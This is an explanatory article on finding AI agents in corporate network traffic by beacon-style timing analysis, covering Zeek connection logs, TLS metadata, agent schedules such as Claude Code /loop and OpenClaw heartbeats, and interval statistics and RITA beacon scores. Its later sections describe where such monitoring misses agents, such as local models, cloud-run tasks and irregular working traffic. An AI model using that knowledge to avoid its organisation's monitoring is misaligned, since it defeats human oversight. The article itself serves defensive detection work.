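# Detecting AI agents from the timing of their network traffic

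## Beacons, agents and what a network sensor records

Beacon detection is a network security technique for finding programs that repeatedly contact the same outside server. Threat hunters, the analysts who search a network for intruders that automatic alarms have missed, use it mainly against malware. They can often find it from the times and lengths of its connections alone, without reading what it sends. AI agents also run with little human attention, and most also depend on a remote service, so the same technique might find them. Its success would depend on how agents communicate and how much of that communication a network sensor records.

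### AI agents and model providers

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text to a person, an agent runs the command or web request specified in the model's output and feeds the result back to the model for its next choice. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent, for the purpose of detection, as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the output into actions, and has tools such as a command shell, a browser or access to files. This definition covers both a commercial coding assistant like Claude Code and a home-made script of a few dozen lines, which has no installer or product name to search for.

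Most agents send their requests over the internet to a model provider, the company or service that returns the model's output. The provider may be the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It may also be a cloud platform that resells the model under the customer's own subdomain, an aggregator such as OpenRouter that offers hundreds of models through one interface, or a relay under an arbitrary domain name. Switching providers often takes only one configuration change. If an agent uses a model on its own machine, through a program such as Ollama, its model calls never reach the network. An agent's tools also make their own connections when they fetch a web page or query a remote service, so one task can involve a model provider and several unrelated destinations.

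### Command and control

Command and control (C2) is the channel through which an attacker instructs malware on a compromised machine, and stolen data often leaves through it too. Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014) argued in *Command & Control* that defenders should concentrate on C2, because intrusions are hard to prevent and an attacker who loses the channel before any data leaves has gained much less.

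The infected machine has to start the conversation. Firewalls generally refuse connections from outside, and the attacker is not sitting at the keyboard, so the malware carries its own schedule for calling out. Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day*, a series by a company that sells hunting software, describes one round. The malware connects, requests instructions, receives a command or nothing, and closes the connection; on the next round it delivers any results. Each such contact is a check-in, and a series of check-ins that recurs on a schedule is a beacon. (Many writers also call the malware itself a beacon, after a component of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation product that real attackers use too.)

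The interval is the time between the starts of two successive check-ins. For check-ins that start at times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) defines it as

dᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ

and treats a low standard deviation of these values as a sign of periodic traffic. Because the measure runs from start to start, it includes the connection itself: malware that sleeps for 30 seconds after a two-second exchange produces intervals of 32 seconds. Jitter is the variation of the intervals around their typical value. Some of it is accidental, from network delays or a busy processor, and some of it attackers add on purpose.

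Early attack tools such as Metasploit held one connection open continuously, and defenders learned to look for connections that ran for days. So attackers switched to short check-ins with a fixed delay. Active Countermeasures calculates that a 30-second delay makes 8,640 evenly spaced connections in three days, which no human visitor to a website would produce. Attackers then deliberately varied the delay, a technique called jitter. In the company's example, a 20-second delay with 50% jitter gives intervals anywhere between 10 and 30 seconds.

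### One connection, field by field

Hunters usually start from flow records, log lines that each summarise one connection, rather than from packets. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, writes these records to a connection log, and the manual page on Zeek's *conn.log* explains the fields. The record below comes from the companion page on Zeek's *ssl.log*, in which Zeek processed the traffic from fetching a website's front page over an encrypted connection.

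| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ts | 1598983678.546522 | Start time in seconds since 1 January 1970, here 18:07:58 UTC on 1 September 2020 |
| uid | CcJfBs3hXLJn7oHVu7 | Zeek's label for the connection, which links this line to other logs |
| id.orig_h, id.orig_p | 192.168.4.142, 58802 | Address and port of the machine that opened the connection |
| id.resp_h, id.resp_p | 13.32.202.2, 443 | Address and port of the server; 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic |
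| proto, service | tcp, ssl | Transport protocol, and the encryption protocol on top of it |
| duration | 0.131 (rounded) | Length of the connection in seconds |
| orig_bytes, resp_bytes | 831 and 34,650 | Payload bytes from the client and from the server |
| orig_pkts, resp_pkts | 17 and 30 | Packets in each direction |
| orig_ip_bytes, resp_ip_bytes | 1,523 and 35,862 | Bytes in each direction with packet headers included |
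| conn_state | SF | The connection opened and closed normally |
| missed_bytes | 0 | Bytes that the sensor failed to capture |
| history | ShADadFf | Order of events, with capitals for the client and small letters for the server |

Timing methods group records by pair, meaning one source and one destination, and study the sequence of start times within each pair. Analysts use the duration field to find connections that stay open for hours. Zeek leaves trailing packets, such as the final acknowledgement, out of the duration. It calculates byte counts from sequence numbers, so the counts can be inaccurate for very large connections.

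A bigger limit for detecting agents is that each connection's record has only one start time. If an agent sends forty requests to its model provider over one connection, the log gains one line, which doesn't show when each request was sent. The line also doesn't identify the program or the person using it.

### What encryption hides and what it leaves

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, hides the payload, such as a prompt to a model, the reply, or a command to malware. Addresses stay readable because the network needs them to deliver packets, and anyone on the path can time and count the packets. Sohail (2026) tested this in *When Agents Look Like Beacons* with simulated traffic in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard agents use to call tools. Without decryption, the sensors recorded handshakes, addresses, ports and flow statistics, but none of the content.

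The TLS handshake also usually reveals the host name of the site the client is connecting to, called the server name or SNI. The client sends it at the start of the connection so that a machine serving many sites can answer for the right one. For the connection in the table, Zeek's separate TLS log lists www.taosecurity.com. The log has no certificate details because TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate. The server name is important for finding agents because many model providers use content-delivery networks, where they share addresses with unrelated sites.

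A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), hides the server name as well. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, the March 2026 standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, calls this name perhaps the most sensitive item that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted. It also notes that unencrypted DNS lookups, which turn a host name into an address, can still reveal the destination, as can the address itself.

ECH is still rare. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, examined Firefox telemetry from April to September 2025 and found roughly 180 million genuine ECH handshakes a day, against more than 60 billion that carried only a dummy version of the extension. The share among agents was probably lower, because most agents are not browsers and OpenSSL, the encryption library in much command-line and server software, still had no ECH support in early 2026. But ECH use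 could rise abruptly for some destinations, because Cloudflare alone accounted for 99.99% of the domains that supported it.

### Why hunters turned to timing

Older defences searched traffic for known content, such as byte patterns from malware, or checked servers against blacklists. Gardiner and colleagues described both approaches as in decline by 2014, because attackers had moved their commands into encrypted channels and abandoned a server or domain once it was blacklisted. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, also lists C2 channels hidden in traffic to popular websites and social media, which many machines on the network contact anyway.

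An attacker can change the server and encrypt the commands, but the malware still has to contact a server. Gardiner and colleagues therefore advised organisations to learn what their normal traffic looks like and to watch for departures from it, such as periodic beaconing. More than a decade later, *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025) assumes a defender who monitors traffic passively, cannot analyse the application layer, and must identify Cobalt Strike's channels from metadata alone.

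This assumes, as Sohail states explicitly, that human traffic is erratic and bursty while malicious traffic is automated and periodic. The assumption was always rough, because a lot of harmless software checks for updates on a timer. It fits agents even less well, because they are automated but mostly legitimate, and their pauses depend partly on how long a model takes to respond.

### Detection, identification and inventory

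Employees usually put agents on company laptops to help with their work. An agent acts with the employee's privileges, so it can read source code, run commands and send data to a provider the company has no contract with. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that 49% can audit every agent action. An organisation has to know that an agent exists before it can audit it. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) quotes the security officer Andrew Obadiaru, whose first step is "to know what you have", and describes a company that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000.

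Confirming that a program is malware is reason enough to act. Canale and Soulis point out that for an agent, the question is whether the organisation has authorised it, which an analyst cannot determine just by showing that something on the machine is automated. It helps to separate three tasks.

*Detection* establishes that something automated is communicating. If the machine at 192.168.4.142 contacts the same server every five minutes through the night, the start times alone are strong evidence that no person is doing this.

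*Identification* establishes that an automated program is an AI agent, and which one. Timing alone cannot do this, because an ordinary program talking to a service that is not an AI model may have exactly the same timing as an agent. A server name that belongs to a model provider strengthens the case, but it shows only that some program uses a model. A nightly script that summarises log files with one model call, and takes no action on the result, would contact the same server.

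*Inventory* is the list of which agents run, on which device and for which user. Correctly identifying connections is not enough to compile it. Two agents on one laptop may call the same provider and appear as one pair, while a single agent with several tools appears as many pairs. The internal address may also belong to a different laptop next week. Canale and Soulis also have the organisation ask whether the user has been told of the policy on AI tools.

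### Where to watch from

How much of this work is feasible depends on where the traffic is observed. The operator of a website that an agent visits can read the agent's requests in full, because the encrypted connection ends at the site, and this helps the operator tell automated visitors from people. It is of little use to the agent's own organisation, because the operator does not see the agent's visits to other sites or its calls to the model, and a whole office often shares one public address.

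Software on the device (the endpoint) can connect the traffic to a process and the process to a user. Canale and Soulis built such a detector for Windows. It looks for a process that both communicates with a model service and has a command shell among its descendants, and it adds evidence from configuration files and installed programs. It can also find local models, and it keeps working when a laptop leaves the office. However, it must be installed on every device, and it misses agents inside virtual machines or containers. Because it takes periodic snapshots, a single scan caught an intermittent agent only about one time in three.

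An inspecting proxy sits between the devices and the internet, decrypts each connection, and re-encrypts it before passing it on. In Sohail's test this exposed tool call names, terminal commands, database queries and local file paths, which would be nearly enough to identify an agent. Every device must first trust the proxy's certificate, and the security team then holds readable copies of whatever employees and their agents send.

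A sensor at the network edge, where internal traffic leaves for the internet, requires nothing on the devices, so it covers all of them, including build servers and personal phones on which the security team cannot install software. It produces flow records and, when readable, server names. Threat hunters developed beacon analysis on records of this kind, and the edge sensor is the main setting for finding agents by timing. It cannot identify which process opened a connection. It also misses laptops that connect from elsewhere, models that run locally, and agents that work entirely in a provider's cloud.

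## When an agent's traffic is regular and when it is not

An agent's traffic comes from several activities that are timed independently. Some connections start when a timer runs out, and these should look periodic. Others start when the model finishes an answer, a tool finishes running or a person replies, so their spacing varies with the work. The mixture depends on the product and its settings, so two agents that call the same model provider can produce quite different traffic.

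### Model calls and tool calls inside a task

During a task, each model call has to wait for the previous answer and for the tool that the answer called for, so no timer decides when the next request leaves. The time between the starts of two successive model calls is roughly

gap = time the model takes to answer + running time of the tool + any wait for a person

and all three terms vary.

*TraceLab* (2026) reports how long tool calls took for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The average was 16.8 seconds, but few calls took nearly that long. For Claude, 70% of calls finished within a second, while the 4.9% that lasted over a minute accounted for 92% of all tool time. Codex was less extreme, with the 3.1% of calls over a minute accounting for 61% of the time. Much of the variation comes from the kind of tool, since reading a file is quick and asking the user a question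 can take minutes. But Claude's shell commands alone took from milliseconds to minutes. *CacheWise* (2026), which also studied coding agents, found that the time between successive requests in a session fluctuated widely.

Users also add pauses. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed 24 hours of production records from a coding agent (35,037 sessions), a search agent (141,376) and an always-on personal agent (2,386). Sessions spent far more time idle than executing, and the idle time included users thinking about their next message or approving an action.

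Those figures describe requests and tools, not packets, but a request to a remote model crosses the network, so its timing shows up in the traffic. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) captured every packet of 3,114 agent runs from the user's end and aligned the packets with the agents' logs. Traffic came in bursts near the start of each step. A run produced about 89 flows on average, from about 40 for programming and data tasks to about 219 for operating interactive applications. Some of the data came from controlled local environments, and Li and colleagues warn that timing in real deployments may differ.

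A tool call's destination depends on the tool. In Claude Code, a web search mostly adds traffic to the model's service, because that service runs the search. Fetching a page adds a DNS lookup and a download from the page's site. If the agent never returns to that site, there is only one record between the two and no interval to analyse. The model provider is the only destination that recurs throughout. It accounted for 57% to 59% of the traffic in two of the five scenarios, question answering and assessing scientific evidence.

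### Scheduled runs and heartbeats

Timers matter most for agents that start work without being asked. Claude Code's /loop command repeatedly runs a prompt while a session is open, for example to check on a software build. If the user supplies an interval, Claude Code converts it to a cron expression, the standard Unix notation for schedules, which has a resolution of one minute.

The runs start late on purpose, so that many sessions do not call Anthropic's servers at the same moment. Anthropic's documentation calls this delay jitter, but an evenly spaced task has the same delay every time. In the documentation's example, a task scheduled for 7 and 37 minutes past each hour is delayed by 14 minutes and runs at 21 and 51 minutes past. The runs are still 30 minutes apart, so the delay does not hide the beacon, unlike the random delays that malware uses. Only a task with uneven gaps, such as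 one scheduled for the hour and a quarter past, can have a different delay at each run.

A user can also run /loop without an interval. The model then chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run, shorter while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. This loop is fully automated but has no fixed period to detect. In some sessions the agent instead starts a background script that passes on each new line of output, so the timing depends on events. Recurring /loop tasks also expire after seven days, which limits how long each one can appear in the logs.

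OpenClaw, an always-on agent that its user can reach through chat services such as Telegram, has a more durable schedule that hunters can look for. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes how the schedule worked in versions from earlier in 2026. Every 30 minutes, or every hour for users who signed in through Anthropic, the software ran a full agent turn in which the model read a checklist and reported anything that needed attention. It skipped the turn outside any active hours the user had set, when the checklist was empty, or when no listed task was due. If the agent was busy, it tried again later. The traffic could therefore have gaps and delays even when the schedule was exact.

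OpenClaw has since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes one called Proactive check, which runs every 30 minutes unless the provider supplies a different interval, and waits until the agent is idle. The migration guide says first-time setup creates the job enabled, but OpenClaw's *Configuration* says it is created disabled. A hunter therefore can't assume that every copy of OpenClaw beacons twice an hour.

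OpenClaw adds an offset of up to five minutes to jobs that recur on the hour, and each job keeps the same offset every time it runs. A job set for a particular hour, such as 07:00, starts exactly then. Hermes Agent, another agent with a long-running scheduler, accepts intervals such as 30 minutes or two hours, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*.

OpenClaw also makes a timed model call that does no work for the user. Providers temporarily store prompts they have already processed in a prompt cache, which makes the next request cheaper. Shortly before the stored copy expires, OpenClaw sends a request that reads the cache and generates no output. This feature is on by default for idle interactive sessions. The cache's lifetime determines the delay before the call, so it can reach the provider when neither the user nor the agent is doing anything.

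### Polling, keep-alive messages and telemetry

Some tools take too long to answer within one request. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can return a task number instead of a result, and the client then polls the server, checking repeatedly until the task has finished. The server can suggest a polling interval and change it during the task. Otherwise the client library's default applies, which is one second in the *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)* and half a second in MCP's experimental Python module. A ten-minute job polled every second would generate about 600 nearly evenly spaced requests. These would go to the tool's server, not the model provider, so a search limited to providers' names would miss them.

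An open connection can carry timed messages too. Intermediate devices and programs tend to close silent connections, so software sends small keep-alive messages to keep them open. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), the 28 July revision removed the protocol's ping message and moved change notifications to a single long-lived stream that clients can choose to open. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends that servers periodically send an empty comment line on such streams, but does not fix an interval. These lines may be regular, but they don't start new connections, so they only add to the bytes, packets and duration of one record in Zeek's connection log.

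The same revision also ended a form of reconnection that Hefner (2025) had proposed in *Support SSE polling via server-side disconnect*, in which a server could close a stream while still computing and the client would reconnect to collect the result. That would have made one slow tool call look like a series of check-ins. Under the July revision, a broken stream loses the request, and the client has to issue it again. Products built on earlier revisions may still behave the old way. MCP tools that run as programs on the agent's own machine produce no MCP traffic at the network edge, although they may open connections of their own.

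Like other installed software, agents also send background traffic, such as usage reports (telemetry) and checks for new versions. Claude Code, for instance, fetches feature flags (remote settings that switch functions on or off) unless someone disables this. Programs generally send such traffic at start-up, after an event or on a timer, and only the traffic sent on a timer forms a beacon.

The documented values below are defaults or limits, and users can change most of them.

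| Source of traffic | Interval | What shifts or interrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code /loop, interval supplied | Whole minutes, 1 minute at the least | Constant delay of up to half the interval, 30 minutes at most; waits while the agent is busy |
| Claude Code /loop, every 5 minutes | 5 minutes less 15 seconds, to stay within a five-minute prompt cache | No added delay |
| Claude Code /loop, no interval supplied | 1 minute to 1 hour | The model chooses again after each run |
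| Claude desktop app, local task | Hourly, daily, weekdays or weekly | Constant delay of a few minutes; stops while the computer sleeps |
| OpenClaw heartbeat, earlier in 2026 | 30 minutes, or 1 hour with an Anthropic sign-in | Active hours, other work, empty checklist |
| OpenClaw Proactive check, current | 30 minutes | Waits until the agent is idle; may start out disabled |
| OpenClaw job on the hour | 1 hour or a multiple | Constant offset of up to 5 minutes |
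| OpenClaw cache request | Just under the cache's lifetime | Idle interactive sessions only |
| MCP task polling | Server's suggestion; otherwise 1 second (TypeScript) or 0.5 seconds (Python) | Ends with the task |
| MCP keep-alive line | None specified | Server's choice; starts no new connection |

### One day of a scheduled coding agent

The day below is invented, but it follows the rules Anthropic documents for local tasks in its desktop app. A developer has scheduled an hourly task that checks open code changes and repairs failed builds. The app gives each task a constant delay of a few minutes, here four, and runs it only while the laptop is awake. When the laptop wakes from sleep, the app replaces all missed runs with a single catch-up run.

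| Time | Event | What sets the time | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Developer opens the laptop; one catch-up run for the night | Person | 5 |
| 09:04 | Run finds nothing new | Clock | 2 |
| 10:04 | Run finds a failed build and repairs it | Clock | 7 |
| 11:04 | Run finds nothing new | Clock | 2 |
| 12:04 | Run works through a reviewer's comments | Clock | 23 |
| 12:20 | Developer closes the laptop, so no run at 13:04 | Person | 0 |
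| 13:40 | Developer opens the laptop; catch-up run | Person | 3 |
| 14:04 | Run finds nothing new | Clock | 2 |
| 15:04 | Run stops to ask for permission; nobody is there | Clock | 4 |
| 16:04 | App skips this run because the last one is unfinished | Clock | 0 |
| 16:22 | Developer gives permission and the 15:04 run continues | Person | 18 |
| 17:04 | Run finds nothing new | Clock | 2 |
| 17:45 | Developer closes the laptop | Person | 0 |

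The nine runs start 34, 60, 60, 60, 96, 24, 60 and 120 minutes apart. Only half of these intervals equal the hour the developer set. The minute of the hour is a better clue, because seven of the nine runs start at four minutes past. The other two start when the developer opens the lid.

The calls inside a run have no such pattern. Suppose the seven calls in the 10:04 run start 0, 7, 12, 31, 238, 251 and 263 seconds into it, with a test suite running between the fourth and fifth. The average gap is 44 seconds, but five of the six gaps are under 20 seconds and the other is 207.

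An agent's schedule is easier to see in the log when the agent reuses its connections. If each run opened one connection to the provider and kept it, the log would contain nine start times, seven of them on the hourly schedule. If each call opened its own connection, those seven would be only about a tenth of the 68 start times in the log. Other calls from the laptop to the same provider, such as the developer's own conversations with the model, would reduce that share further.

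### How predictable agents are

Security advice often presents agents as more predictable than people. TechTarget's *5 clues your network has shadow AI* lists three signs of automated processes, including AI agents: requests at "steady, predictable intervals", activity outside working hours, and repeated request sizes. It gives no measurements for any of them. It notes that monitoring systems, backups and scheduled jobs can look similar, and advises checking whether the behaviour matches a documented workload.

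Many scheduled runs start at steady intervals, but the calls within a run are often unevenly spaced. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) timed six web agents from the website's side. They gave each agent the same instructions, to visit seven pages in a fixed order and perform one short interaction on each, and repeated the task 30 times per agent. These conditions favoured regularity, but the agents' timing still differed. Gemini was slow, with even intervals, and Claude was fast and consistent. ChatGPT sent short bursts separated by long pauses, and seven of its 30 trials lasted roughly 700 seconds. Kang and colleagues attribute the timing mainly to how each system is built, and caution that it may change with the task or the website. Gemini's regular spacing lasted only as long as the task, so it would not by itself produce a beacon that recurs through the day.

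Whether an agent is active outside working hours depends on where it runs and who starts it. OpenClaw's earlier heartbeat ran day and night unless the user restricted its hours, so on a server its traffic would have stood out at 3 a.m. The scheduled agent on the developer's laptop would have stopped sending traffic at 17:45.

Request sizes repeat only under some settings. By default, OpenClaw's earlier heartbeat sent the whole conversation history each time, which was around 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) by OpenClaw's estimate. Users could instead have each heartbeat start a fresh session, which cut each request to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens and probably made the requests similar in size. Within a task, each request builds on the previous one and its result, so requests tend to grow until the agent shortens its history.

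The security executive Zohaib Ahmed describes nearly the opposite in an interview by Zorz (2026), *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*. He says that agents set up by employees use the employees' own credentials, so most logs appear to show "that person being very busy". Ahmed sells detection software and was talking about activity under a user's account, not intervals between connections. Still, his description fits an agent that works only when an employee asks it to, and TechTarget's fits one that runs on a timer.

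A pattern can also be recognisable without being periodic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents' multi-step workflows and use of tools produce characteristic patterns in the volume and timing of their encrypted traffic. Li and colleagues tested 13 existing classifiers on packet features such as size, direction and timing, with addresses masked. The best classifier identified which of five scenarios an agent was working on in 72.7% of runs. Their data contained only agents, so the result doesn't show that the same features would distinguish an agent from a backup program. It does suggest that a method looking only for equal intervals would discard much of the information in the traffic.

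### Daily rhythms seen by websites

A 24-hour cycle is much slower than a heartbeat and can reveal whether people are behind the traffic. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, can observe this cycle across many sites. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, plotted hourly traffic by region for AI fetchers, which retrieve a page when a user's question calls for it, and AI crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for training or search. Lester expected only the fetcher traffic to vary with people's sleep schedules.

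ChatGPT's fetcher had a strong daily rhythm, with quiet periods that generally matched the night in each region. Perplexity's fetcher also had a daily rhythm, with a smaller offset between regions. Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, had none, and Lester concluded that the hypothesis was not entirely correct. The three companies' crawlers had no discernible daily pattern either, only small spikes and dips like those of a cluster of servers restarting.

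This is indirect evidence for an organisation searching its own network. The measurements combine many users' requests into hourly totals, which cannot show whether any single program calls at fixed intervals. Lester also compared fetchers and crawlers, not the products that Akamai classes as agents, such as ChatGPT-Agent. The safest conclusion is that a quiet night does not rule out an agent, because automated traffic that people set off can follow their daily schedules. A single laptop may also be quiet at night only because its lid was closed.

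### Agents with no model calls to observe

The place of measurement also determines which traffic can be observed. When a fetcher in a provider's cloud retrieves a page for an employee, the website receives the request from the provider, and the employee's organisation records only the connection to the chat service.

The same holds for whole agents that run in the cloud. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run on its own infrastructure, even when the user's computer is off. If the developer's hourly task ran there, neither the wake-ups nor the model calls would cross the office network. The sensor might record the developer signing in to read the results, but at times the developer chose. Any regular pattern would appear elsewhere, such as in the logs of the service that stores the code.

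When an agent runs its model locally, its model calls don't appear in network traffic, but its other connections do. If it runs on a schedule, it could still contact a mail server every half hour, and the server's name wouldn't suggest AI.

Some agents use both local and remote models, which can remove the network traffic that timing analysis detects most easily. OpenClaw's heartbeat documentation suggested using a cheaper model for the heartbeat, such as a small one running locally through Ollama. If a user did this and kept a remote model for everything else, the half-hourly model calls would no longer cross the network, and the provider would receive only the irregular ones.

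## Interval histograms and jitter statistics

The simplest way to find a timer, such as an agent's heartbeat, in a connection log is to measure how much the intervals between connections vary for each pair of hosts. Threat hunters have built this measurement into tools that score every pair on a network. Their developers tested these tools on malware, so any estimate of how well they would find agents is mostly inferred from how the scores work.

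### From a log to a histogram

The software first groups connection records by source and destination. The source is normally an internal address, while the destination can be an external address or a server name. The *AC-Hunter User Guide*, the manual for version 6.3 of Active Countermeasures' commercial threat-hunting product, describes both options and a third for web traffic that passes through a proxy. Server names work better for traffic to model providers, because one name can resolve to several addresses.

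Grouping by address would split such a provider's traffic across several pairs. Active Countermeasures measured a similar effect with test malware that connected every 30 seconds and chose at random between two relay servers. The intervals clustered near multiples of 30 seconds, and each cluster was about half the size of the one before.

Next, the software sorts each pair's start times and calculates the intervals between them. Suppose an agent's heartbeat opens a connection to its provider at 09:00:00, 09:29:55, 09:59:57, 10:29:57 and so on until 13:00:04. The nine start times give eight intervals of 1795, 1802, 1800, 1806, 1798, 1801, 1799 and 1803 seconds.

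A histogram shows how many intervals there are of each length. AC-Hunter rounds intervals down to whole seconds, so 4.8 seconds counts as 4. In the user guide's example, 30 intervals last 2,048 seconds and ten last 2,049, so the histogram has only two bars, which are adjacent.

Real histograms usually have a few stray bars as well. In a training exercise, Active Countermeasures lists the gaps between packets from a machine that contacted one server about every 1.07 seconds. What looks like an extra packet splits one of these gaps into 0.09 and 0.96 seconds. A missed check-in would instead leave one interval of twice the usual length. The statistics therefore have to tolerate some intervals far from the schedule, even when the timer is exact.

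### Measures of spread

For n intervals d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, the mean and standard deviation are

m = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

s = √( [(d₁ − m)² + (d₂ − m)² + … + (dₙ − m)²] / n )

The standard deviation is in seconds, which makes it a poor way to compare fast and slow schedules. A spread of five seconds is trivial for a half-hourly heartbeat and large for a program that connects every ten seconds. Dividing by the mean solves this and gives the coefficient of variation:

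CV = s / m

A CV near 0 means the intervals are nearly equal. *Query To Detect DNS Beaconing*, from the log-analysis software company Gravwell, applies the CV to DNS lookups. The query drops host names with too few lookups and sorts the rest by CV, most regular first.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) uses medians in place of means. If M is the median interval, then

MAD = median of |d₁ − M|, |d₂ − M|, …, |dₙ − M|

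The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance, in seconds, of an interval from the median interval, M. Dividing the MAD by M gives a relative measure similar to the coefficient of variation.

Bowley skewness measures whether the intervals spread equally far on both sides of the median. It uses the quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3, which cut the sorted intervals into four equal parts, so that Q2 is the median:

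Bowley skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that Q1 and Q3 are equally far from the median. Hunters look for values near 0 because a program that varies its delay at random often does so evenly around a central value. Black Hills Information Security's *Detecting Malware Beacons With Zeek and RITA* describes a ten-second interval with 20% variation, where half the intervals fall between 8 and 10 seconds and half between 10 and 12. Waits for people and slow tools tend to produce a long tail of large values and therefore a positive skewness. If Q1 and Q3 are equal, as they are for a perfectly regular beacon, the formula divides by zero and the software needs a special rule.

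### Why hunters prefer medians and quartiles

Outliers easily distort the standard deviation, as Blankmeyer notes in *ROBSCALE*, a program that computes a more robust alternative. Active Countermeasures ran test malware for a day that beaconed with a fixed delay of 30 seconds, and recorded 2,859 intervals of 30 seconds and three others, of 2, 28 and 174 seconds. The standard deviation works out at 2.7 seconds, or 0.5 without the 174-second interval. The MAD is 0 in both cases.

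The sample output in the training exercise, from an older version of the company's open-source tool RITA, contains a more extreme case. One machine connected to a server 210 times, and 109 of the intervals, just over half, were exactly 300 seconds. The MAD was therefore 0, even though the longest interval exceeded the shortest by 29,398 seconds (more than eight hours).

This tolerance helps when an agent's timer triggers most of a pair's connections and something else triggers the rest. But the timer must produce at least half of the intervals. Below that share, the MAD can rise from almost nothing to many minutes.

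### A heartbeat and a working agent

The table compares the heartbeat above with an invented series from an agent at work. The working agent makes nine model calls between 10:39:57 and 10:43:49 and opens a new connection for each, so the log records when each call starts.

| | Heartbeat | Working agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (seconds) | 1795, 1802, 1800, 1806, 1798, 1801, 1799, 1803 | 4, 11, 3, 47, 6, 130, 9, 22 |
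| Mean | 1800.5 | 29 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 40.5 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.002 | 1.40 |
| Median | 1800.5 | 10 |
| Median absolute deviation | 2 | 6.5 |
| Q1 and Q3 | 1798.5 and 1802.5 | 5 and 34.5 |
| Bowley skewness | 0 | 0.66 |

The standard deviation of the working agent's intervals is larger than their mean. The 130-second interval contributes 78% of the variance, but the coefficient of variation (CV) would still be about 1 without it, so the irregularity doesn't come only from one slow tool. With so few intervals, the statistics also depend on the formula used. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n raises the CV to 1.49, and another common way of calculating quartiles lowers the skewness to 0.60.

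A hunter who ranked pairs by CV would find the heartbeat near the top of the list and the working agent far down. The heartbeat only wakes the agent on a schedule, so this method misses the agent's work, which is what the organisation most needs to know about. An agent that works only when someone asks it to has no schedule to find, so a low rank is no evidence that the agent is absent.

The median and median absolute deviation (MAD) of the intervals make a heartbeat easy to find only if it opens one connection each time. If it opens three connections a few seconds apart, about two-thirds of the intervals will be a few seconds long, and both statistics will describe the spacing within each heartbeat rather than the time between heartbeats. One remedy is to treat connections less than, say, five minutes apart as a single run, and to measure from the start of one run to the start of the next.

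### RITA's beacon score

RITA, short for Real Intelligence Threat Analytics, reads Zeek logs and is free to use. Active Countermeasures rewrote it for version 5 in 2024, and its *Intro to RITA v5!* explains that the tool analyses the previous 24 hours of traffic every hour. Version 5 shows beacons to addresses, beacons to server names and long connections together, where older versions needed a separate command for each.

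The beacon score has four parts. Active Countermeasures' *Analysis Overview*, part of the documentation for AC-Hunter, gives them equal weight:

beacon score = 0.25 × timing + 0.25 × data size + 0.25 × duration + 0.25 × histogram

AC-Hunter uses RITA's analysis. The settings of RITA 5.0.8, listed in pkg.go.dev's *config* (2024), contain the same four parts, and the user can change the weight of each. Neither document discusses agents, so the last two columns below are inferences about them.

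| Part | What raises it | Half-hourly heartbeat | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Regular intervals | High | Depends on how the software scales the spread |
| Data size | Similar amounts of data in each connection | High if every heartbeat starts a fresh session | Low, because requests tend to grow |
| Duration | Consistent connection lengths over time | High on a machine that is always on | Low if the task is short |
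| Histogram | Flat sections in the pattern of connections | High | Low |

The names of the last two parts are a little misleading. The duration settings include a minimum number of hours in which the pair appears and an ideal number of consistent hours, so a pair that is active for more of the day probably scores higher. One of the histogram settings also counts hours, which suggests that the histogram shows the number of connections per hour rather than the number of intervals of each length. A half-hourly heartbeat would then appear as a flat line at two connections per hour.

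One of Active Countermeasures' test results fits this reading. Malware with a delay that varied between 225 and 300 seconds produced an interval histogram with many peaks, but AC-Hunter gave it 100% for the histogram part. The company attributes this to smoothing. But such malware makes 13 or 14 connections in a typical hour, so its hourly counts would be nearly flat even without smoothing.

The documentation doesn't give the formula for the timing part, and the result for agents could depend heavily on it. Suppose that a tool gave full marks for a MAD of 0 and none for a MAD of 30 seconds or more, with a straight line in between. The two series would score

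heartbeat: 1 − 2/30 = 0.93

working agent: 1 − 6.5/30 = 0.78

The working agent does well here, although its intervals range from 3 to 130 seconds. If the tool divided the MAD by the median interval instead, the scores would be

heartbeat: 1 − 2/1800.5 = 0.999

working agent: 1 − 6.5/10 = 0.35

A fixed scale in seconds favours series with short intervals, because those intervals can't differ by many seconds. It also penalises slow schedules, since an hourly job that varies by half a minute would score zero. RITA's settings contain no fixed number of seconds for this purpose, but its code could still use one, so it is worth checking the code before using the timing score to find agents.

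The data-size part reflects a regularity researchers have measured in malware. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* found that the number of packets per connection in botnet traffic typically had a standard deviation below 1. The median botnet connection carried about 1,000 bytes, compared with 14,000 for normal traffic. Malware with no new instructions repeats the same short exchange, and a heartbeat in a fresh session may behave similarly.

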